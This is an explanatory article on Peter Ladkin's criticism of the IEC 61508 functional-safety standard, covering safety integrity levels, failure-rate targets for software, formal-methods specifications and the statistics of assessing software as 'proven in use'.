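# Peter Ladkin on IEC 61508 and standards for software in safety-related systems

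## IEC 61508, its committees and Ladkin's part in them

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of a system's safety that depends on its electrical, electronic and programmable parts working correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition in the late 1990s and the second in 2010. Some industries have similar standards of their own, such as EN 50128 for railway software. Where an industry has none, engineers use IEC 61508.

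Peter Bernard Ladkin is a computer scientist who ran a research group at Bielefeld University from 1995 until retiring in 2017, and also heads two technology-transfer companies under the name Causalis. Ladkin criticised IEC 61508 before joining the committees that maintain it, and continued to do so as a member. Most of the criticism concerns software, which the standard grades on a scale also used for hardware.

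### How the procedure works

*An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) uses a level crossing to show what the standard covers. Lowering the barriers when a train approaches is a matter of functional safety, but lead in the barriers' paint is not, although it can also hurt people. Ladkin then gave a case where this distinction causes trouble. An aircraft maker who replaces mechanical controls with electrical ones may get more reliable controls, but also adds wiring that can catch fire. Because the fire is a non-functional danger, an analysis under IEC 61508 can count the improved reliability and miss the added fire risk.

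Engineers who follow the standard begin with the machinery that does the work, such as a robot arm or a heated vessel. They list the ways it could hurt someone and estimate how often each would happen and how bad it would be. Then they compare each estimate with a tolerable risk. If the estimate is too high, they can redesign the machinery to remove the danger, or they can add a safety function, which is an action the system must perform to keep the danger acceptably unlikely. *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2016) gives the example of a sensor that shuts the robot off when somebody comes near. The whole procedure forms a life cycle of 16 steps, from first concept to disposal, with the hazard analysis at step 3 and the building of electronic safety functions at step 9.

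The tolerable risk comes from outside the engineering. The first edition defined it as risk that is acceptable given "the current values of society", and defined safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Ladkin pointed out that German roads were safe by those definitions, with more than 5,000 deaths a year, because people evidently accepted the figure and went on driving. In practice somebody has to choose a number. Ladkin (2019), in *Duty of care and engineering functional-safety standards*, says the usual one in Britain is an added chance of death of one in a million per year.

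Once engineers know how much a safety function has to reduce the risk, they give it a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades that limit how often it may fail dangerously. The table shows the bands for functions that act continuously or often, and its right-hand column converts them for a single unit that never stops running.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
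| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Suppose a heated vessel overheats about once every 1,000 hours and would burst each time if nothing relieved the pressure, and that the tolerable rate is one burst in two million hours. The engineers fit a temperature sensor, a small controller and a relief valve. When the temperature passes a limit, the controller opens the valve. If this safety function fails and nobody notices, the next overheating bursts the vessel, so bursts will happen about as often as the function fails. The function may therefore fail at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which makes it SIL 2. The three components share that allowance. If the valve uses 3 × 10⁻⁷ and the sensor 1 × 10⁻⁷, that leaves 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the controller,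 which runs a program. Since 2009, Ladkin has pressed the question of whether the program must also meet a numerical target.

If the vessel overheated only once in several years, a different table would apply. That table grades a function by how often it fails when called upon, and SIL 4 requires fewer than one failure in 10,000 calls.

Read literally, the standard requires a SIL 4 function to fail at least once in a billion hours, which Ladkin called perverse. The band has this lower limit because the standard allows nobody to claim a lower failure rate. This drafting fault is easy to fix, but the gap at the other end of the scale matters more. The software engineer Martyn Thomas observed that a safety function which may fail once in 10,000 hours gets no SIL, and so no guidance, although such a rate can be hard to achieve and people may depend on it. The lower limit is also too high for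 some products. If a type of car component runs for 10¹⁰ hours over the life of the whole fleet, one dangerous failure in a billion hours means about ten dangerous failures.

Another weakness is treating each harmful event separately. Ladkin's example was a jet fuel, tested in the 1980s, that burned less fiercely after a crash but would have needed new pumps and pipes, with some added danger of engines stopping in flight. The first edition did not warn that an engineer could remove the fire hazard, reduce the engine hazard to its own tolerable level, and still end up with an aircraft more dangerous overall than the old one.

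Ladkin (2013), in *IEC 61508 Weaknesses and Anomalies*, traced the procedure to the process industries, where it works well. If a pipe may burst, engineers can clad it or fit pressure sensors and valves. The procedure is harder to apply to a vehicle whose driver and control system start over-correcting each other. At design time, usually nobody knows where in the range of the controls that oscillation lies or how often the vehicle will get there, so there is no rate to reduce. Air traffic control presents a similar problem, because nobody has statistics on how often modern airliners would collide without controllers. But one of Ladkin's good examples is also from aviation, the interlock that stops a Boeing 767 from deploying reverse thrust in flight. The procedure seems to suit any industry as long as a separate device can prevent the danger and somebody can count how often it arises.

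### Who writes the text

IEC 61508 is biased towards process plants because it belongs to the IEC's subcommittee SC 65A, whose field is industrial-process measurement, control and automation. Maintenance teams of experts under SC 65A draft the revisions. The team MT 61508-3 maintains Part 3, on software, and Parts 4, 6 and 7, according to DKE's *Maintenance of IEC 61508-3, -4, -6 and -7*. Audrey Canning, a British engineer, was its convenor in 2013 and still held the post in 2024.

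The experts draft the standard, and the countries vote on it. SC 65A sent the draft of a new Part 1 to the national committees in February 2025 and gave them until May to respond (IEC 2025, cover sheet). Germany's national body is DKE, the commission for electrical standards. Its committee GK 914 handles functional safety and has a software working group, AK 914.0.3. A German expert who wants to change what the standard says about software therefore has to persuade the working group, then the international team, and then enough of the voting countries.

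Voting on the final text of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still listed Part 3 as in development. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association, an industry group that nominates experts to the British committee, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

### What binds, and what a judge may make of it

Standards contain normative text, which anyone claiming conformity must follow, and informative text, which is guidance. The first three of IEC 61508's seven parts contain its main requirements. Within those parts, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The English legal rule that companies must reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" appears only in an informative annex, because French and German law use other principles.

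The distinction is much less clear in court than in a committee. According to Ladkin, who says he is not a lawyer, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which prosecutes companies after accidents at work, has used conformity with IEC 61508 as a benchmark since the late 1990s. His evidence, some of it oral, is what HSE officers told him and other specialists over the years, including in a mailing-list message whose archive he could no longer find. The evidence for Germany is firmer. In *Third White Paper*, Ladkin (2013) reported from Ingo Rolle, the secretary of GK 914, that the second edition has counted as the state of the practice there since 1 February 2011. DKE tells manufacturers that experts, prosecutors and judges rely on standards to establish the facts, though DKE has an interest in people thinking so.

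KAN, the German commission for occupational safety in standardisation, had lawyers examine court rulings. KAN's *Judges consider standards and specifications to be highly "informative"* reports that the courts occasionally referred to informative content but never consciously discussed what "informative" means. Many rulings cited a standard only by number, without giving any of its content. The study covered standards in general, so it cannot show how a court would treat IEC 61508. An engineer who skips an informative annex can claim conformity but may still have to explain the omission to a judge who pays little attention to the "informative" label.

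Ladkin ran into the same problem over cybersecurity. The 2010 edition requires engineers to identify every reasonably foreseeable hazard, including those that arise from malevolent action. It only recommends, with "should", that they analyse the threats and then work out security requirements. No clause obliges anyone to meet those requirements. In July 2018 Ladkin proposed to the maintenance teams that each "should" become "shall" and that designers have to fulfil the requirements they write. A rival proposal would have removed malevolent action from the hazard analysis. When someone raised the legal duty of care in a small group discussing the two proposals, the chair replied that "we are not concerned with the law here". Ladkin took this to mean that lawyers should deal with the law, and thought that was a mistake for a document that prosecutors use.

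Judging by the IEC (2026) summary of the new Part 1, neither side got what it wanted. The third edition keeps the binding security requirements in the hazard and risk analysis, which the rival proposal would have removed. It has none beyond that phase and refers readers to other documents, so it apparently still lacks a duty to fix what the analysis finds, which was the point of Ladkin's proposal.

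### From critic to committee member

Ladkin came to the committees through an argument on a mailing list. In May 2009 Ladkin posted two notes to a list for safety engineers at the University of York, and later published revised versions in *IEC 61508 Case Study* (Ladkin 2013). The notes describe a plant owner who guards the site with drones. A contractor writes the software that compares three altimeters, and offers proof that it worked carefully and used respected methods. The regulator wants a failure rate instead. Both appeal to IEC 61508, the dispute goes before a judge, and the reader has to decide who is right. Several engineers replied, most often Bertrand Ricque, who later chaired the French committee on functional safety.

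Ricque then suggested to the chair of the German committee that they invite Ladkin in. Ladkin told this story in an August 2023 tribute to Ricque, which survives in a reply by Daniels (2023). Ladkin spoke to the German committee in October 2009 and turned the York notes into a working paper for GK 914 the same month. He was then invited to its working groups, and in January 2010 he presented them with suggestions on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a specification or program has a given property.

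According to Ladkin's *Hot Issues in Software Safety Standardisation* (2012), the German software group met six or seven times a year for the next three years. It worked on formal methods and on pre-existing software, which is software written earlier, often for another purpose, that someone wants to reuse in a safety function. DKE published a paper on pre-existing software in September 2012. By February 2013 the German committee had put a concrete proposal to the maintenance team, which was about to discuss it in Frankfurt, ahead of a formal revision planned to start in 2014. Ladkin was one of the people who worked on the committee's proposals. He was still rude about the standard in the 2012 talk, telling the audience that it had started at 50 pages, was incoherent in places, and had then grown to 110, and adding, "Not my fault! I came in later".

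By May 2016 Ladkin was a member of the international maintenance team, and he announced on another mailing list that it was time to find out what the standard means by "software safety requirements". Finding out took a few hours. If a member of the team needs that long to work out the meaning of a basic term from the text, a manufacturer's engineers will hardly do better.

During the revision Ladkin wrote papers for colleagues on the committees, and in December 2017 he collected them in a draft book of a couple of hundred pages, *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto* (Ladkin, 2017). It covers statistical evaluation, key concepts, and safety and cybersecurity. Ladkin (2017), in *Preface*, explains that he chose "manifesto" because he needed a word for a series of argued positions that might change as opinion in the committees changed. Some proposals win consensus there, and others languish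 "no matter how technically well-justified". The book is advocacy for other participants, and he says in the preface that one aim is to change the minds of the engineers who review the standards.

The suggestions of January 2010 took more than fourteen years to become a published document, IEC 61508-3-2, a technical specification on formal methods. A technical specification ranks below a full IEC standard but can set requirements. By August 2023 the draft was out for a vote by the national committees, and publication was due at the end of August 2024. The new Part 3 refers to 61508-3-2 and incorporates an earlier specification, 61508-3-1 of 2016, on reusing software.

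Ladkin's documented roles are modest. According to RVS Group, the website of the former Bielefeld research group, Ladkin has been active in standardisation with DKE and the IEC since 2010. Ladkin was an invited expert in the German working groups, belonged to the maintenance team and wrote proposals, some of which the committees took up. Canning convened the team, and the national committees decided what became a standard.

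In August 2024, Ladkin and colleagues discussed new standards work to follow ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety. Ladkin was reluctant to join. The work on Part 3-2 had just finished, and he told them that the experience had not been uplifting and that he had had too much exposure to standards committees in the past few years. Another reason was that DIN, the German member of ISO, charges its experts a fee for taking part.

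## What a safety integrity level means for software

Anyone who builds a safety function under IEC 61508 has to show that it fails no more often than its SIL allows. For the function's software, Part 3 instead has tables of development methods marked "recommended" or "highly recommended" for particular SILs. A manufacturer who has used suitable methods for SIL 3, for example, does not have to show that the program achieves a SIL 3 failure rate.

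Ladkin (2010) reported in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508* that many members of the national committees believed the standard could only recommend ways of writing software, because testing cannot show that a program meets any SIL above 1, and in practice cannot show SIL 1 either. Ladkin called the result "disastrous" because Part 3 then does not require anyone to demonstrate any property of the finished program.

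### The inherited number

The heated vessel's controller was allowed 1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. If its electronics account for 6 × 10⁻⁸ of those, the program's limit is 4 × 10⁻⁸, even if nobody writes it down. If the program fails more often than that, the vessel will burst more often than anyone agreed to tolerate.

Ladkin gave the general argument in a mailing-list post of January 2015, which Ricque (2015), in *Statistical Assessment of SW*, quoted in full. Software cannot move anything by itself, so a safety function always belongs to a unit of hardware and software, and the SIL sets a target for that unit. When the program outputs a wrong value, the hardware may make up for it by luck, but mostly the unit fails too. The program therefore has to be right nearly as often as the unit does:

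P(program correct) ≥ P(unit correct) − ε

Here ε is a small allowance for the lucky cases. The SIL sets a minimum for P(unit correct), which implies a minimum for the program too.

Ladkin rejected the usual objection that a program has no failure probability because it is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. He defined a function that is 1 when the program's output is correct and 0 when it is wrong. The function is fixed, but nobody knows which input will come next. Because the input is random, the function's value is random too, so correctness has a probability. Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering at City University London, had been giving much the same answer for thirty years. Ricque (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, replied to a post in which Littlewood wrote that the uncertainty lies in when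 a program will receive an input that makes it fail.

One can still object that the inputs are not random, since a locomotive runs on fixed track. Ladkin replied that its load, the wind and the ice on the rails vary, and that the designer does not know which route it will run on. The weather varies whatever one thinks probability is, but, as Ladkin acknowledged, the point about the route works only for people who accept probability as a measure of ignorance.

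A program's reliability depends on how often each input occurs. For example, a program that only ever received an input it handles wrongly would have zero reliability. Yet according to Ladkin, IEC 61508 sets its reliability targets without mentioning the distribution of inputs.

Ladkin's drone story shows how large an inherited number can be. Each of a drone's three altimeters fails about once in 100,000 hours, usually by reading zero, and the software then has to side with the two good ones. If it sides with the broken one, the throttles close and the drone drifts down onto the neighbourhood. The owner plans 200,000 hours of flight and has promised the neighbours that an accident is less likely than not, which Ladkin turned into a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ accidents an hour. With three altimeters, the software faces a two-against-one dispute 3 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour. Dividing the limit by this rate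 gives one twelfth, so the software may get at most one dispute in twelve wrong. (The people in the story argue over 96%, 98% and 99% correct votes, and Ladkin left it as an exercise to explain why only 99% will do.)

The owner then argues that even if the software inherits a number, that number is too lax to reach SIL 1, so the standard requires no evidence for it. This seems wrong on the story's figures, since 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour lies within the SIL 1 band. The regulator answers more simply that he has a duty of care and has seen no evidence of how the software behaves.

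Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) wrote in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that they knew of very few cases in which anyone had adequately demonstrated an inherited figure to an assessor, though they thought such demonstrations should be routine.

### Doing without the number

Aviation regulators face the same problem and leave software out of the failure-rate calculation. In March 2015 Ladkin drew a small fault tree for the mailing list, in which a piece of equipment fails catastrophically if either its hardware or its software fails. The airworthiness rules limit the total to about one failure in a billion hours, so hardware and software must each have a limit too. Mike Ellims replied that the heads of a certification panel at the FAA, the American aviation regulator, had explained in person that they apply the one-in-a-billion figure only to hardware. They do not consider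 a failure rate for software because they do not believe anyone can calculate one reliably. Spriggs (2015), in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, added that DO-178, the software standard for civil aircraft, bases its requirements on the severity of the risk and ignores the probability.

If nobody can measure the failure rate, it makes sense to demand more care where a failure would kill more people. The safety record of airliners also supports this position. Littlewood, who disagrees with the FAA's view, inferred from Boeing's statistics that critical computers on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 had failed about once in 100 million hours. But that evidence took hundreds of millions of hours in service to gather, and it cannot show how much of the success came from the prescribed methods. The argument also fits IEC 61508 less well than DO-178, because a SIL is defined by a failure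 rate and not by how bad the accident would be.

Les Chambers, another member of the list, understood IEC 61508 as permitting a developer who follows the right processes to install software in equipment with a given failure probability, but not to claim that the software itself is that reliable. He had also seen many organisations become better run because a contract required them to comply with the standard. Ladkin agreed about the effect of contracts but called that permission "incoherent". The equipment's failure probability covers the software inside it, so in most cases nobody can demonstrate that probability without showing something about the software's reliability.

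Ladkin has himself defended process in a similar way. In *Collected stopgap measures* (Ladkin, 2018), he answered a critic of the standard's demand for almost 60 documents. He suspected that having to write 60 documents makes a team pay more attention to its software than having to write three.

Ricque questioned what a probability for software would measure. A system can fail because the program departs from its specification, the specification omits a situation, or the hardware malfunctions. A single figure combines all three, so it is a poor guide to what to repair. But the vessel bursts in each case, and the SIL limits the total number of failures from all three causes.

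In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) went further and attacked the whole practice of applying hardware statistics to software. They noted that IEC 61508 accepts such techniques and that DO-178C, the current version of the aviation standard, rejects them. This is compatible with Ladkin's complaint, because IEC 61508 offers the statistics as guidance for pre-existing software and never requires them. In an earlier post, *What do we know about software reliability*, Tudor (2020) preferred to give reasons for trusting a program. Good reasons may be more useful to an engineer than a weak estimate, but the owner of the vessel cannot use them to work out how often it will burst.

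Ricque accepted that the standard was inconsistent, but said he preferred to laugh about it and look for pragmatic solutions case by case. He had some experience of trying to correct the standard, and said it took seven years to write a rigorous replacement for a faulty text in an annex to Part 2. The committee kept the faulty text and appended the replacement, so readers had to work out which was correct.

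### A failure that counts only once

IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions satisfactorily under stated conditions for a stated time. It defines "software safety integrity" as the part of safety integrity that concerns systematic failures "in a dangerous mode of failure" attributable to software. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design fault, and the standard treats all software failures as systematic.

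Ladkin and Littlewood tested these definitions on the example of a chemical reactor. A sensor briefly malfunctions and reports a temperature spike while the reaction is proceeding normally. The safety function should respond by opening a relief valve and starting the emergency cooling, but the software gets this wrong and the valve stays shut. No harm results, because the reactor was not overheating. The failure still counts against safety integrity because the software did not perform its safety function, but it does not count against "software safety integrity" because it was not dangerous.

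A defender could say that "mode" means a kind of failure. Then ignoring a high reading is a dangerous kind of failure even if this particular reading was false, so both definitions cover it. The wording allows this interpretation but does not require it. The choice matters to anyone counting failures in an operating log. In 2010 Ladkin advised counting them all when assessing a program, because nobody can tell whether a failure is dangerous without knowing the surrounding system.

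### Tracing requirements and choosing methods

Several objections in Ladkin's 2013 white paper on the weaknesses of IEC 61508 do not depend on the inherited number. He criticised the standard's process-plant model of safety, which suits vehicles badly, and its use of the term "dangerous failure" for every dangerous condition or behaviour. An airliner that pitches down sharply near the runway at the pilot's command may be in danger of crashing, but nothing has failed. Designers leave pilots that authority for good reason, for instance so that they can avoid another aircraft.

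Another objection is that the standard does not require engineers to trace software safety requirements back to the requirements on the whole system. Without that link, a number that applies to the vessel can be lost by the time somebody writes the program. Ladkin noted that the German committee was worried about tracing but had not yet dealt with the inherited number. In his 2012 talk, he reported that experts disagreed about whether the standard already ensured tracing. When he worked through the text in 2016, he concluded that a software safety requirement is a given reliability in executing safety functions, expressed to a given confidence. On that reading, the standard defines software safety requirements as numbers and then lets developers meet them with a list of methods.

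Ladkin objects to the method tables because he thinks good practice in writing software is the same at every SIL. His evidence comes from a large military aeroplane whose software developers had followed DO-178B, an earlier version of the aviation standard. Some of the software met level A, the strictest, and some met level B. According to Ladkin, reviewers found no significant difference in quality between the two. The worst pieces had one defect in every 10 lines of code and the best had one in 250. The case weakens the idea of graded methods but doesn't refute it, because it covers only one aeroplane, and A and B are neighbouring levels on a different scale from SILs.

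More generally, nobody has shown a dependable link between a method and a failure rate. Bishop had already said in *SILs and Software* (2005) that such a link could at best hold on average. In his 2010 proposals Ladkin cited the British company Praxis, which had measured its own code for decades and produced up to a hundred times fewer errors than was usual in safety-critical software. But those figures reflected the company's culture and long-serving staff as well as its methods, so a competitor could tick the same entries in the table and do much worse. In a 2020 exchange to which Daniels replied, Ladkin called the standard's treatment of formal methods "check-boxy" because it covers whether a developer used them, but not how, why or for what.

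Because the tables were weak, Hennell, Woodcock and Woodward instead proposed replacing them with a reasoned scheme that would still base the choice of checking techniques on the SIL. Developers could then still spend most effort where failure matters most, which is the practical advantage of grading.

Ladkin did not insist on abolishing SILs. In 2010 he proposed a separate scale for software, running from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, with an extreme level beyond it. Developers would demonstrate the three ordinary levels by statistical testing, although the third would take about 34 years of failure-free testing. By 2013 he conceded that SILs were perhaps too entrenched to remove. European railways had adopted them with different boundaries, and people used them for many purposes the standard had not foreseen. Removing them might also do harm, since engineers need some indication of how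 critical a component is. He still objected to using SILs to choose software methods.

### Proving exact properties

Ladkin proposed instead to look at the finished software and its documents, and to prove particular things about them. IEC 61508 already recommended "formal methods", but there are hundreds of these, and an assessor cannot tell from the label what anyone has proved.

Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, illustrated the problem with UML, a diagram notation for designing software. Most people would say that drawing a design in UML is not a formal method. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a later version of the argument, explains that this is because a UML diagram need not have a single exact meaning, so two engineers can read it differently. But if a commercial tool automatically translates the diagram into program code, the tool gives it one definite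 meaning, so perhaps the developer has used a formal method after all. The program may still be no better, because the tool may contain a fault or the diagram may describe the wrong behaviour. Ladkin also imagined a summer intern who proves that a design meets its requirements and uses the work for a university class. The company could record that it had used a formal method, even if she had misunderstood the requirements or the engineers had since changed the design.

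Ladkin therefore listed 26 separate tasks for which industry already had mature mathematical techniques. He had worked on the list with the Finsbury Group, an informal circle of software engineers that included Littlewood, Bishop and Martyn Thomas. The accompanying proposals follow a program through its development:

- The developers write exact requirements and check that they do not contradict each other.
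- They prove that the design fulfils the requirements.
- They prove that the source code, which programmers write, fulfils the design.
- They prove that the object code, which the processor executes, fulfils the source code.
- They show that run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, cannot contribute to a dangerous failure.

Exact requirements are harder to write than they look. Ladkin's example was "the door shall not be shut after the horse has bolted". If there are two doors, it is unclear which one the rule covers, and somebody has to decide when a horse that is starting to run counts as having bolted.

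Bernd Sieker, a colleague of Ladkin's, spent one person-year reviewing existing techniques for the list, which then went through about a dozen meetings of the German software group. The result was IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), Part 3-2, the technical specification usually called IEC TS 61508-3-2. It replaces the phrase "formal methods" with "mathematical and logical techniques". Its introduction states one of Ladkin's points, that software can still fail at run time after its developers have used the methods recommended in Part 3.

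The specification is built around assurance points. An assurance point consists of two items, each a piece of software or a document, and a property of the pair that can be proved mathematically. For example, the items could be a design and the source code, and the property could be that the code does what the design specifies. An assessor can then ask for that proof, which is much better than asking whether the company used formal methods. The definition requires only that a proof is possible in principle. According to a note to the definition, the full proof may be too complex to write out and check reliably.

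Developers who claim conformity must write an unambiguous formal specification of the software's safety requirements. Beyond that, they need to satisfy only the clauses relevant to the stages where they apply mathematical techniques, and they must justify their selection. For example, a company could prove that its code matches its design and rely on ordinary testing for the compiler, the program that produces the object code.

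The specification also does not require anyone to demonstrate the inherited number. According to IEC, successful use of assurance points increases confidence that the software meets the requirements of its SIL, and so raises its "systematic capability", another grade from 1 to 4, which measures that confidence. A proof can rule out whole classes of error, which is probably worth more to a plant owner than another tick in a table, but it does not produce a failure rate. Requirements can be wrong, and people can make mistakes in proofs.

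DIN (2026) published the German edition under the same title in February 2026 as a pre-standard, which ranks below a full German standard. The German project started in May 2020, and DIN lists GK 914 as the responsible committee.

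## When past operation justifies reusing software

A proof can show that code matches its design, but it does not give a failure rate. The owner of software that has run for years may have evidence of its failure rate, because the owner can count the hours of operation and the failures. IEC 61508 calls an element, such as a sensor with its program, "proven in use" when the evidence for accepting it is its past operation.

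In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022), Ladkin explained why companies want to use past operation to justify reusing software. A colleague's firm makes chemical-plant sensors that have not failed for software reasons in decades, but it wrote the software before the standard existed. Under the ordinary rules, the firm would have to rewrite the software by the approved methods, replacing a reliable program with an untried one. In a February 2016 talk on his work with Littlewood, Ladkin asked the audience to imagine riding in a mine lift. One engineer says that the safety software has run for fifteen years without failing. Another says that the firm rewrote similar software because it lacked the right paperwork, and that the new version has perfect documentation and is making its first trip.

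The 2010 edition allowed reuse if the new use was "sufficiently similar" to the old one. Ladkin agreed that a good record should count, but thought this condition far too lax.

### The sensor that had never failed

Ladkin (2013) made the case in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* with an invented supplier of temperature sensors. Version 1.4 of the software has been running for up to a year in 100 installations, and the supplier has logged slightly more than half a million hours with no failures. Then the maker of some auxiliary chips in the sensor discontinues them and offers a newer model. The supplier checks the new chips and satisfies an assessor that they carry out the old instructions exactly as before. A customer wants the sensor for a SIL 1 function, which may fail at most once in 100,000 hours.

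The old plants normally ran at about 100°C. Occasionally something went wrong, the temperature rose to 500°C with caustic substances in the air, and the operators shut the plant down. In the customer's plant, these conditions occur for a few hours every day. The conditions are within the sensor's specification, so the assessor accepts the use as sufficiently similar. But the new chips tolerate them less well and report errors more often, sometimes four at once. The software has room to log two such bursts. On the third, the log overflows and the sensor stops working. This fault never appeared in the old plants because the operators shut them down after every such incident, which restarted the software. In the new plant, the sensor fails about every two weeks, about 300 times as often as SIL 1 allows.

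Repairing the log does not make the operating record good evidence for version 1.5, which is new software in a new environment. The supplier also cannot be sure that the old logs caught every failure. Ladkin calls the sensor with version 1.4 "disproven in use".

### How many hours are enough

Suppose a program answers separate demands, and each has the same probability p of going wrong, whatever happened before. The chance that n demands in a row all succeed is

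(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, and to 1% when pn is about 4.6. A supplier therefore needs about 3/p failure-free demands for 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, and about 4.6/p for 99%. For a function that acts continuously, hours replace demands and p becomes the failure rate per hour.

The table applies this to the upper limit of each SIL band, as Ladkin and Littlewood did. The last column adds how long 100 units would have to run.

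| SIL | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% | Failure-free hours for 99% | 100 units, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 4 months |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 3.4 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 34 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 340 years |

For functions that act only on demand, 95% confidence takes 30 failure-free demands at SIL 1 and 30,000 at SIL 4. (Ladkin's 2013 paper gives the same hours but labels them 90% and 95%, which understates the confidence they provide.)

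"95% confidence" is easy to misread. Suppose a thousand suppliers all have software that fails at exactly the SIL 1 limit. After 300,000 hours each, about 50 of them will have seen no failures by luck, and each of those could report 95% confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets the limit. This slightly overstates what the calculation supports, because that chance also depends on how likely the software was to be good beforehand. They add that statistics alone are not enough if the software must meet the limit.

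IEC 61508 has its own table in the informative Annex D of Part 7, which Daniels and Tudor reprinted. Most of its figures are ten times higher, apparently because they are based on the strict end of each SIL band. By that table, half a million hours would not be enough even for SIL 1. In the reprinted version, the SIL 1 row also lists fewer hours for 99% confidence than for 95%, which must be a misprint somewhere. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, also faulted the table for giving intervals with a lower limit as well as an upper one, when a user only needs to know that the failure probability is small enough.

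### What the record has to show

Assessors had told Ladkin that many developers simply look up their logged hours in the table and claim the corresponding SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood replied that the formula holds only if the software and its record meet several conditions, and that the developer must show that each one is met.

The software must carry nothing over from one run to the next. Ladkin gives the example of a counter that keeps its value between runs and overflows when it passes 255. A run succeeds if the counter starts at zero but fails if it starts at 255, so the probability of failure is not constant.

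Taken literally, this would exclude nearly all software, since most programs store something. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore accept programs that are "effectively stateless". For example, a controller that acts when a temperature rises too fast has to store earlier readings, but an engineer can split it into a part that calculates the rise and a part that responds to it, and the second part stores nothing. Another example is a reactor protection system that returns to the same starting state after every use. All the readings between one reset and the next then count as a single input. The developer must prove that the software always starts from that state, or identify every run where it did not and exclude those runs.

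Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs must also occur with identical frequencies in the old and new uses. They describe software with a maintenance mode, which a technician enters through a special combination of inputs. In this mode the software displays its internal data and stops doing its normal job. The customer may not know that the mode exists, and the supplier's operating records leave it out because it seems irrelevant. If the new application occasionally produces that combination by chance, the software will fail on those occasions, even though the inputs match the history in every other respect.

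Past operation justifies reusing software only if every failure was detected and recorded, including any that another fault masked. The sensor's supplier could not guarantee this because the logger had failed.

Finally, no unnoticed factor may influence the software. The developer of one moderately critical program assured assessors that the program did not depend on GPS and called no library functions known to use it. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working. Ladkin (2022) retells a similar case from the North Sea, where jamming disabled a ship's radar. The manufacturer said the radar did not use GPS, but one small component turned out to rely on GPS time signals.

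Ladkin and Littlewood applied these conditions to a common request. A client wants to run a SIL 3 function on a real-time operating system and has logs of about 100 million hours of operation without failure, three times what the table requires. Ladkin (2015) explains more clearly why this does not work, in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. The formula for continuous operation assumes that a failure is equally likely in any two periods of the same length. But an operating system already on a path to a crash is much more likely to fail in the next few microseconds than one that has just started.

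The client could instead treat everything from start-up to shutdown as one run. The input is then the whole sequence of events during that time, and the same sequence will hardly ever occur twice. Ladkin concluded that the client would have to show that exactly the logged sequences will occur again, which is implausible. This seems too strict, because the formula requires old and new runs to come from the same source, not to repeat one another, just as a pollster can estimate opinion in a town without interviewing the same people twice. But even showing that the runs come from the same source is very hard with such long and varied sequences. Linux also deliberately leaves some memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers, so even a restart does not remove everything from the previous run.

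Annex D nevertheless calls the statistical approach "particularly appropriate" for operating systems. In his 2016 talk, Ladkin called that sentence "woefully misleading". He also said the annex confused the formulas for separate demands with those for continuous operation, and nobody had changed it since 1997.

### Getting past SIL 1

Even a perfect record is usually too short for the higher levels. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a June 2013 post to the System Safety mailing list at Bielefeld University, Ladkin (2013) reported that most people in the committee discussions thought it implausible that companies would have enough good data even for SIL 2. In the sensor story, the supplier repairs the software, proves much of it correct and collects another half a million failure-free hours in the harsher environment, which is enough for SIL 1. When a customer asks for SIL 2, the supplier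 is two and a half million hours short and can only ask the customer to come back in two or three years. The customer instead buys from a competitor who keeps poorer logs but has followed the recommended development methods, which the standard allows.

The limit is less severe for functions that act on demand, because engineers can simulate demands much faster than a plant would produce them. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which was allowed no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this requirement. By the formula, 99% confidence takes about 4,600 tests without a failure.

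For continuous functions, Ladkin suggested using more of the information in the logs. Compilers and chips can behave in ways that the source code does not determine, so the same step in a program may not always lead to the same internal state. If the logs show how often each step leads to each state, an engineer can model the software as a Markov process, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them, and then calculate how likely the software is to fail dangerously. Ladkin (2013) reports in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* that Littlewood suggested this approach after Ladkin's earlier attempt to treat software as fully deterministic had failed.

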